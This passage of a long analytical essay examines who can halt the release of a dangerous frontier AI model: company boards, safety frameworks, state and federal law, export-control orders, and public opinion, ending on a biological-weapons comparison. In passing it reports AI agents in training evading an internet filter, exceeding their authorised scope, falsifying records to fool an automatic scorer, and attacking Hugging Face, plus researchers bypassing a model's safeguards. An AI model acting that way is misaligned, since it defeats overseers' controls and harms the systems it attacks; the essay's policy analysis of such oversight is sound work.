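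Delaying a release also costs money. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, once all the computing capacity it has ordered is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic would pay more than $9 billion over a three-month delay, but it would lose less than that because it could still use the machines for its existing models or for safety research.

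The larger loss probably comes from customers moving to a rival with a better model. Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz considers this growth slow for Anthropic. He attributes the slowness partly to a period when its models were less useful than its rivals', though he says seasonal effects may have contributed.

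A company whose sales depend heavily on having the best current model has a strong reason to release the next one quickly. Sales lost to a delay appear in the next quarterly report, while the damage from a rushed release is uncertain and may come much later. Even directors who consider both honestly may therefore give too much weight to sales.

The listing could ease or increase this pressure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Anthropic received about $79.4 billion from the offering. That is enough to pay SpaceX for more than two years, so Anthropic can afford a long delay better than a company that needs new investors every few months. But its employees can now see from the daily share price how much a delay might cost them. OpenAI received its November funding after pausing its training twice and shelving a model, which suggests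 that investors will tolerate some caution.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment and not to "bend to either business or political pressure". Anthropic had also told investors that its mission might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Yet Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the company would not slow frontier AI development on its own, and that its business plan depended on using AI to build better AI. The two positions are compatible if Amodei means only that Anthropic will hold back a model it considers unsafe, but his promise gives nobody else the right to make that judgment.

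### Who decided, from 2023 to 2026

A major test of a board's power came on 17 November 2023, when four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The dismissal did not concern a release. The directors had full legal authority to remove him. The investors had no vote, and no outsider could have ordered the board to take him back.

When four of OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, almost all the staff demanded his return, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him. The directors risked being left with a company that had hardly any employees. They reinstated him within five days, and three of the four left the board.

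A board that wants to stop a popular chief executive from releasing a model now has to consider the defeat of OpenAI's directors in 2023. It might do better to object to one release than to dismiss him, since staff would be less likely to leave over a delay of a few months. At Anthropic, if Mowshowitz is right about the votes, a similar alliance would have a formal right to overrule the trust, so the founders and employees would not need to threaten to leave.

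In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under Anthropic's rules at the time, the board could approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust. The trustees might have resisted by replacing directors, but no customer, shareholder or regulator could have made the company keep the promise. OpenAI's framework already allowed the company to lower its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to announce the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

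Both exceptions weaken the frameworks when competition is most intense. A company loses least by pausing when it is well ahead of its rivals, and Anthropic kept its commitment only for that situation. An actor under competitive pressure could release a dangerous system without breaking either framework.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refused advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers could use the model's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI's framework probably made the release more cautious, but OpenAI itself had defined the Critical level, run the tests and decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Its directors' safety committee could have halted the release, but the framework gave no outsider the power to do so.

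In August OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its models for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September it paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, after an agent in training got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. It said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Politicians were asking questions by then and may have influenced these decisions, but no regulator had ordered a pause, and OpenAI could decide for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

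That same month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that had worried its researchers. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, so the early steps of the process seem to have worked. But the decision was still management's, and no outsider could have forced them to shelve the model. The new safety requirements OpenAI mentioned in November also appear to be its own, so it would be free to relax them.

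Most of these decisions show restraint, and the shelved model is evidence that a developer will give up revenue for safety. But the testers, the framework and the internal committee all inform the same few executives, who can overrule each of them, so these checks are not independent constraints. Every step appears to work while those executives are cautious, but if they become convinced that a rival is about to win, they can accept a weaker safeguard at one step and amend the rules at another.

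The board is the best candidate for a second constraint inside the company, since it has the power to veto a release and its members need not share the chief executive's interests. It would be strongest if the chief executive had not chosen the directors, and if they could see test results for themselves and had enough time to act before a release. The clearest sign that this constraint works would be a board halting a release the chief executive wanted, but none of the 2026 decisions is publicly known to be such a case.

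## Law, regulators and governments

A government can stop a release that a developer's managers, directors and staff all want. It can refuse permission, demand information, order a company to withdraw a model, or punish the company afterwards. Whether these powers prevent harm depends on when they take effect, whether the authority learns of the danger in time, and whether the law covers internal use of a model.

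| When the power acts | Main laws in December 2026 | Does it cover internal use? | Would the authority know in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | China's assessments of public AI services | No | Yes, for public services |
| Through disclosure and audits | EU AI Act, California's SB 53 | SB 53 does, the EU Act mostly does not | Sometimes |
| By ordering a withdrawal | EU AI Act, US export controls | Very little | Only if the developer or a tester tells it |
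| After the harm | Liability and criminal law | Yes | Too late for the first disaster |

### Permission before release

Under a licensing system, an official can stop a product by withholding approval. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its American distributor sent better evidence that it was safe. By the time the company withdrew its application in 1962, doctors abroad had linked the drug to thousands of birth defects. But the company had given tablets to about 20,000 Americans in supposed trials, which needed no approval, and at least 17 babies in the US had defects as a result. An AI law that covers only release would similarly leave internal use unregulated.

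Neither the United States nor the EU requires a licence for frontier models. China comes closest to requiring one. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. The assessment is more about forbidden content than catastrophic risk. The rules exempt organisations that do not offer their systems to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a developer's internal research.

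The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's executive order of 2 June, sets up a voluntary arrangement. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Early access gives officials time to find problems, at least in cybersecurity, but a developer can decline to take part because the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

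### What developers must disclose

The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. They must also publish a report on each new model before or when they give outsiders access, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. The state may therefore learn of a release only on the day it happens.

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of AI models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set in writing. That may be too slow, because the six weeks between the first warning signs at OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face could easily have fallen between two quarterly summaries.

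Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody, so the Hugging Face attack may not have qualified. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents falsified some records, but mostly to fool an automatic scorer, so a regulator might struggle to apply that clause.

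California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but cannot order a company to hold back a model. A developer breaks the law if it violates its own framework, although it can weaken the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

Other state laws add somewhat more scrutiny:

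- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Legislators had originally voted to ban releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments brought the law closer to California's and apparently dropped the ban.
- Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028, which could show whether a company actually follows its framework.
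- California's SB 813 provides for independent organisations to assess AI models from January 2027, but the Office of Sen. McNerney, the state senator who sponsored it, describes the framework as voluntary.

The EU's AI Act gives its regulator earlier notice. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that frontier models generally exceed. The Commission can then demand documents and test the model. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice also send it a safety report before releasing a model on the market. However, the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and generally leaves out models that a company uses only for internal processes. It would probably not have covered the research model that did most of the damage at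 Hugging Face.

### Orders to withdraw a model

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine the company if it refuses. Article 101 of the AI Act caps the fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, the maximum would be about $2 billion, or eleven days' revenue. That is a serious penalty, but a company that feared losing its lead might prefer to pay it. A model withdrawn from Europe would also remain available elsewhere.

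No authority appears to have used the AI Act or an American state law to block a frontier model so far. Italy's data protection authority kept ChatGPT out of the country for about four weeks in spring 2023, but on privacy grounds.

### How the US government suspended Claude Fable 5

The most far-reaching withdrawal so far came ten days after Trump's order disclaimed mandatory licensing. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

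On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

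Lutnick relied on export control law. The department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence to export a particular item, without first making a public rule. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called Lutnick's action the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises two main doubts about the order's legality. The regulation the letter cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the order covered nearly all foreigners. And using a hosted model may not count as an export, because the user receives only answers, not the weights. The government could reply that distillation lets rivals copy a model's abilities from its answers. But the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though engineers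 can work backwards from the program to its source code.

Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was at least plausible, because some answers might themselves be controlled technology. He also pointed out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it. Opponents sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

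The danger was also disputed. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the result a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. It did train a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and the controls ended soon afterwards.

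The government therefore had something close to a veto over a public frontier model, and used it by sending a single letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The department could therefore act quickly, but nobody outside it had to check the evidence.

The letter worked because Anthropic kept the model on its own servers and complied. American staff could presumably have kept using the model internally. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have recalled them, and export rules exempt software that is already widely available. The letter also arrived three days after release, which might have been too late to stop a fast attacker.

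Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* warned that without broader safety rules, the department might be able to act only through private, one-off orders. Dario Amodei had argued that same month for a government power to block dangerous models, based on outside testing and with protection against political favouritism, but the Fable order was not based on outside testing and had no such protection.

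### How liability deters, and where it fails

A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to avoid causing it. Suppose a release would earn an extra $100 million but has a 1 per cent chance of causing $20 billion of damage. If courts were certain to make the company pay in full, its expected bill would be $200 million, so it should hold the model back. Changing any one of these assumptions can make the release look profitable.

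| Assumption | Expected bill | Does the company gain by releasing? |
|---|---|---|
| The company would pay for all the damage | $200 million | No |
| It has only $5 billion to pay with | $50 million | Yes |
| Victims have a one in four chance of proving their case | $50 million | Yes |
| It believes the chance of disaster is 0.01 per cent | $2 million | Yes |

Victims could find it difficult to prove a case against a developer. An attacker might use several models, or alter one whose weights anyone can download, and a court might decide that the attacker alone was responsible. American victims who sue for negligence must also show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Companies' voluntary safety promises could help them. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that courts may come to treat common safety practices as the standard, even for companies that never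 promised to follow them.

Europe is making such claims easier. Under a revised directive, people can seek compensation for defective software without proving that the maker was careless, if the software went on the market after 9 December 2026. Judges can also presume that the defect caused the harm if technical complexity makes that too hard to prove. However, the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so it might not cover some open-weight models.

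Liability is weakest against a developer that underestimates the danger, because the company uses its own estimate to judge how much it might have to pay. Compulsory insurance could partly correct this, since the insurer would set the premium using a separate estimate. The United States has required nuclear operators to carry insurance since 1957, and they now also contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. But the law that requires this insurance also limits what operators owe, and no insurer could pay for a disaster costing trillions of dollars.

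Executives personally risk prison, and they cannot insure against it. In his June order, Trump told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but prosecutors usually have to prove intent. Nobody appears to have intended OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so ordinary hacking law is hard to apply to that case.

### Washington's voluntary approach

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check those controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They also accepted outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. Unlike some statutes, the accord covers training as well as release. But it is voluntary,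 and the government cannot penalise a company for breaking it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has more power. It can act against a company that misleads customers about its safeguards. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face-recognition models built with users' pictures. In September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. But FTC investigations often take months or years, and a developer that is open about a model's dangers may not have misled anyone.

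In October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on the risks, and its charter includes considering whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a requirement would help the government learn about these incidents sooner, but the force can only recommend it.

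Federal officials could weaken the state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

### Proposals for licensing, shutdown or a ban

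Members of Congress have proposed powers at every stage. The table draws mainly on Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and, for the first bill, on Biometric Update.

| Bill | What it would do | When it would act |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Make release conditional on taking part in an Energy Department evaluation programme | Before release |
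| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban the release of superintelligence, and pause advanced development until a new agency exists | During development and before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Let the commerce secretary suspend development, release or internal use | When catastrophe seems imminent |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Make developers able to shut down their systems, and let the homeland security secretary order it | When a system causes certain catastrophic incidents |
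| AI Agent Accountability Act and CLAIM Act | Make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents | After the harm |

What the ban covers depends heavily on how the bill defines superintelligence. The bill's criteria include speeding up AI research, getting into secure systems without permission, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents had already met the criterion on secure systems in July. The ban could cover existing models if meeting any one criterion is enough, but a model that meets all of them may not exist for some time.

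The FRONTIER Act deals most directly with internal use. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the version introduced in July. The largest developers would have to hire government-licensed inspectors with access to records at any time. An inspector who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days on preliminary evidence, or for 90 days, renewable, after a written finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through this process, so they could no longer use a letter like Lutnick's for that purpose.

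The inspectors would make the government much more likely to hear of a danger before release. They would have mixed incentives, though, because the developer would choose and pay them. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, about 5 per cent of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter. Executives may fear the criminal penalty more, which could be up to ten years in prison for wilful violations.

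The July version of the bill would have overridden large parts of the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would stay in force. Lau and colleagues reported that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

A separate Senate draft would also let the government block unsafe models, but it would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). State laws are modest, but replacing them with a federal veto would be risky if the officials who held it did not want to use it.

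Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, and he can veto their bills. They will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto.

### When the government wants the system

These powers work as safeguards only if the government is at least as cautious as the developer. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to remove its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president compel companies to supply goods for national defence. He then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the Pentagon and its partners from using the company's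 products. Within a day, OpenAI agreed to supply its own models for classified work.

The Pentagon argued that a private company should not decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. This is a serious objection, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Anthropic replied that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI could do. Both arguments can be right, since a use may be legal only because legislators have not yet considered it.

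The government still got a frontier system after Anthropic refused, because another supplier was willing to provide one. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a parallel designation. When the Commerce Department suspended Fable in June, Hegseth said the order proved he had been right to exclude Anthropic. Rozenshtein noted that Anthropic's side could see the order as part of a campaign to punish the company. The Commerce Department may have had a sincere security concern, but outsiders could not easily tell, because it had published neither its evidence nor the standard it applied.

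A government can also run a dangerous system itself, and many of the laws above would not apply to it. The EU's AI Act exempts military, defence and national security uses. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. In China, a 2017 law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, so a developer there would have even less legal ground to refuse.

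Under a 2023 Pentagon directive, senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

Liability is also weaker against governments. People who lived downwind of American nuclear tests in Nevada sued over cancers they blamed on fallout, and in 1984 a judge ruled for several of them. An appeals court overturned the ruling in 1987 because Congress had not allowed lawsuits over such policy decisions. Congress set up a compensation scheme only in 1990, decades after most of the tests. A company that builds a product to the government's specifications can often claim similar protection, so a developer working for the military may have less to fear from victims' lawsuits.

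### What secrecy removes

The Fable order was private but soon became public. Anthropic announced it the same day, Bloomberg published the letter four days later, and opponents were in court within two weeks. If the model had belonged to a classified programme, the company could not have told its customers why it had disappeared. Staff who spoke to a journalist would have risked prison, and whistleblower laws would have protected them far less.

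Judges may not see the evidence either. After an American bomber crashed in 1948, the widows of three civilians on board sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the report would reveal secret equipment, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted this claim without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, contained little about the equipment but described maintenance failures that would have helped the widows.

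The remaining checks are mostly inside the state. Inspectors general can investigate secret programmes, but the president can dismiss them, and Trump removed about 17 in January 2025. Members of the congressional intelligence committees can ask questions, and Congress can refuse money if its members know what the money is for. Congress funded the Manhattan Project, but only a handful of its members knew the money was for an atomic bomb.

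## Public opinion

Public opinion can stop the release of a dangerous AI system only by influencing someone who can veto it. People must learn of the danger, care enough to act, and reach that person before the release. When a programme is classified, the public knows little that it could object to.

Outsiders often hear of a danger too late, or never. Those who do hear of it may worry but do nothing. People who want to act have four main routes, each with a weakness.

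| Route | Whom it reaches | How long it takes | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | legislators and presidents | months to years | voters choose a candidate on many issues at once |
| Boycotts | the developer's executives | weeks to months | internal use has no customers to lose |
| Local planning | councils that approve data centres | months to years | a council judges the building, not the model |
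| Reputation | executives, investors and possible recruits | days to weeks | it depends on continued attention, and on leaders who mind |

Boycotts look especially weak, because many people who distrust AI use it anyway. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that, of 5,119 adults surveyed, 49 per cent used chatbots and 40 per cent expected AI to harm society. Customers who leave may also switch to another frontier developer. When some users cancelled ChatGPT in early 2026 over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, Claude rose to the top of Apple's app chart. OpenAI soon added wording on domestic surveillance to the agreement, so the protest had some effect, but it did not reduce the use of frontier AI.

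### What Americans want

Far more Americans are worried about AI than excited by it. In late June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent were equally both. The answers had barely changed since June 2025, when 50 per cent were more concerned.

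Most people also want the government to act. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a poll of 1,002 registered voters taken from 15 to 18 May. Seventy-seven per cent said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 80 per cent put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an autumn poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

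But very few people want to stop AI altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a survey of 2,051 adults conducted from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would harm people on their own initiative, and wanted development to slow down. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which means much of the public feels the same pressure from a rival as developers do. Both could happen if China slowed down too, but voters in Fox's May poll split 51 to 49 on whether to coordinate AI regulation with other countries.

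In a January poll of 1,005 registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), 63 per cent lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI properly.

### How much it counts at an election

A politician can safely ignore a popular policy if few people base their vote on it. Pew surveyed 5,062 adults, including 3,917 registered voters, from 28 September to 4 October, before the November elections (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*). In that survey, 84 per cent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote, while 44 per cent said the same of AI, which ranked eleventh of sixteen issues (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*).

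Polls that ask for a single top issue leave even less room for AI. In the Associated Press's election poll, about four in ten voters chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues combined. In a post-election poll mentioned in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), more than half of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor. These results are compatible, because voters can consider many issues important but name only one as their top issue. The post-election question also combined AI with data centres, which worry people for other reasons.

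The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared public preferences on 1,779 policy questions with what the US government later did. After they accounted for the preferences of the rich and organised interest groups, the views of average citizens had almost no separate effect on policy. But most of those questions were probably never prominent in an election, and voters may have more influence over those that are.

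In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British research group, published a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Reading about environmental damage made them most willing to act, and reading about human extinction made them least willing.

### Opposition to data centres

The American campaign against data centres fits that result. In a Gallup survey conducted from 2 to 18 March and published in May 2026 as *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their local area, including 48 per cent who were strongly opposed. Gallup modelled the question on one it has asked about nuclear power plants since 2001. In the same survey, 53 per cent opposed a local nuclear plant, and that figure has never exceeded 63 per cent.

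The exact figure depends on the wording. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens at about the same time and found 49 per cent opposed, 21 per cent in favour and 30 per cent neutral. Many of the people who told Gallup they were opposed may therefore have had only a mild preference. Opposition has since hardened, at least among voters. TechRadar (2026) reports that an August poll by Heatmap Pro found 75 per cent of 2,045 registered voters opposed to a local data centre, and that strong support had fallen from 13 to 4 per cent in a year.

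In April, Gallup asked opponents of data centres an open question about why they opposed them. Half mentioned the resources that data centres use, chiefly water and energy. About a fifth mentioned the local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher electricity bills. Most of the remaining answers expressed concern about AI itself.

These objections became law in dozens of places on 3 November, when voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, estimated that the industry and its allies had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to Mother Jones. Even if the group exaggerates, that spending evidently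 did not win the industry these votes.

Some accounts overstate how drastic the results were. The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) suggests ten statewide bans, but the votes were local, and the article counts at least six places that banned construction and halted all planned facilities. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Several other measures apply only above a threshold, typically 25 megawatts of electricity, or last only 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval.

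Data centres also featured in contests for higher office. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points. But in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, cautioned against attributing such results directly to data centres.

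The most widely quoted totals for blocked or delayed data center projects come from Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI security company 10a Labs. Its first report, in 2025, counted $64 billion in projects, of which opponents had blocked $18 billion and delayed $46 billion. Later totals of $156 billion for 2025 and $130 billion for the first quarter of 2026, apparently from the same tracker, also combine blocked and delayed projects. All these totals are a poor measure of lost capacity because a delayed project may still open, a blocked one may move to another county, and the sums reflect developers' stated spending plans.

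### Why this does not select against dangerous systems

A council that refuses a data centre does not know which models it would have run. The same building could be used to train a dangerous system, answer customers' questions or test another model for safety, and it would use as much water and power in each case. Mother Jones traces much of the movement against data centres to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from xAI's site. The residents' complaint about the air would be just as strong whichever company's model ran there.

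Some serious AI work also falls below the usual threshold for the new limits, which is 25 megawatts. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, which would have drawn roughly 3 megawatts at about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. The largest training runs need far more power, but a single server running an open-weight model draws only about as much as three or four kettles.

Local limits could still slow every developer by making computing scarcer and more expensive, which would give regulators and safety researchers more time. But they would not slow everyone equally. The National Law Review points out that sites already running or fully approved become more valuable when new ones are hard to build. The limits may therefore protect the lead of the companies with the most capacity, which are also the most likely to build the first system with a new dangerous capability.

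### Earlier technologies that the public held back

European consumers restrained a technology when they turned against genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s. British supermarkets took GM ingredients out of their own-brand food, and the EU approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. Since 2015 an EU law has let each country ban growing them, and more than half have done so in all or part of their territory. However, European farm animals still eat large amounts of imported GM soya. Few shoppers object, because shops do not have to label the resulting meat and milk.

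Human reproductive cloning met resistance even sooner. Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult cell. Within a year, 19 European countries had signed an agreement to ban cloning human beings, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. The United States never passed a federal ban, but the Food and Drug Administration said anyone who tried it would need its permission. Nobody is known to have cloned a person since. Public revulsion was only part of the reason. The method was also unreliable, with Dolly the only live birth from 277 attempts.

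Public opposition did not stop West Germany from accepting new American nuclear missiles in 1983. Polls showed that most people were against them, and in October more than a million joined protests across the country. Parliament approved the missiles in November, and the first arrived within days. Chancellor Helmut Kohl's coalition had supported the deployment and still won the election that March. Many voters who disliked the missiles must therefore have cared more about other issues.

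| Technology | Could people see it? | What would waiting cost? | Who could say no? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM food in Europe | Yes, where shops labelled it | Little, since ordinary crops were available | Food regulators and supermarkets |
| Human reproductive cloning | Probably, once a child was born | Little, since most infertile couples had other options | Fertility and medical regulators |
| Missiles in West Germany | Yes | A weaker position against the Soviet Union, in the government's view | The government that wanted them |
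| Frontier AI | Public products, but not internal use | Perhaps a great deal of money, medical progress and military power | Mainly the developers |

Frontier AI is more like the missiles than like GM food, because fear of a rival makes waiting look risky. The missiles were eventually removed, but under a 1987 treaty that also bound the Soviet Union.

### Before a disaster, or only after one

Campaigners for AI regulation disagree about whether the public can force change in time. Some think it can if campaigners start with harms that people already notice, such as electricity bills or chatbots that form relationships with children, and then widen their demands. Others expect politicians to act only after a catastrophe. A third group doubts that even a catastrophe would be enough, and points to how quickly governments lost interest in preparing for pandemics after Covid-19.

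Historical examples support both sides. Governments banned human cloning before anyone had cloned a person. But in the United States, a bill to tighten drug regulation had stalled until July 1962, when newspapers reported that the country had narrowly avoided a thalidomide disaster. Congress passed it that October. In 2011, within days of the Fukushima accident in Japan, the German government reversed its plan to keep nuclear plants open for longer. In both cases a disaster mainly in other countries was enough to prompt action, but Congress already had a bill before it and German politicians already faced a large anti-nuclear movement.

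The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 was a warning of this kind, and bills to deal with such dangers already existed or soon followed. Polls show little sign of a public response. Six in ten registered voters told Fox in January that the use of AI was moving too fast, and 64 per cent of adults told the Associated Press and NORC much the same about its development in the autumn. The questions and samples differ, so this comparison could miss a small change, but it would probably show a large one. Congress had passed no law on frontier models by the November elections, and the voters who turned against the industry that month did so mostly over land, water and power. The attack had harmed a company that most people had probably never heard of, and there were no injured families to appear on television.

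Concern for reputation seems to have restrained AI developers more than votes have. Journalists and politicians were watching OpenAI when it paused training and shelved a model after the attack, though its own concern about safety may also have influenced those decisions. The evidence so far therefore favors the view that public opinion forces a developer to stop only after a disaster. If that view is right, public opinion can protect people only if the first disaster is small enough to recover from.

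## What biological weapons show about capability and restraint

Nobody can yet test the constraints on AI against an AI catastrophe, so people often look to biological weapons. They argue that governments have employed tens of thousands of people to turn diseases into weapons, and some had weapons ready to fire, yet no catastrophic release followed. They conclude that whatever held those governments back will probably hold AI developers back too.

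This premise is partly wrong, because people have used biological weapons and accidents have killed people too. The rest has several possible explanations, only one of which depends on staff refusing to take part.

### Attacks and accidents so far

*A Short History of Biological Warfare* (Carus, 2017) identifies German sabotage in the First World War as the first organised campaign by a state. Japan's attacks in China before and during the Second World War were the most extensive and account for almost all the known victims of biological warfare, most of them Chinese civilians.

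The Japanese army's main biological unit operated in China from 1936 to 1945 and experimented on prisoners, according to EBSCO's *Unit 731*. Tsuneishi's *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army’s Biological Warfare Program* uses Japanese military records to document the deaths of 850 victims up to 1943. The attacks on Chinese towns and villages killed many more, with historians' estimates ranging from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand.

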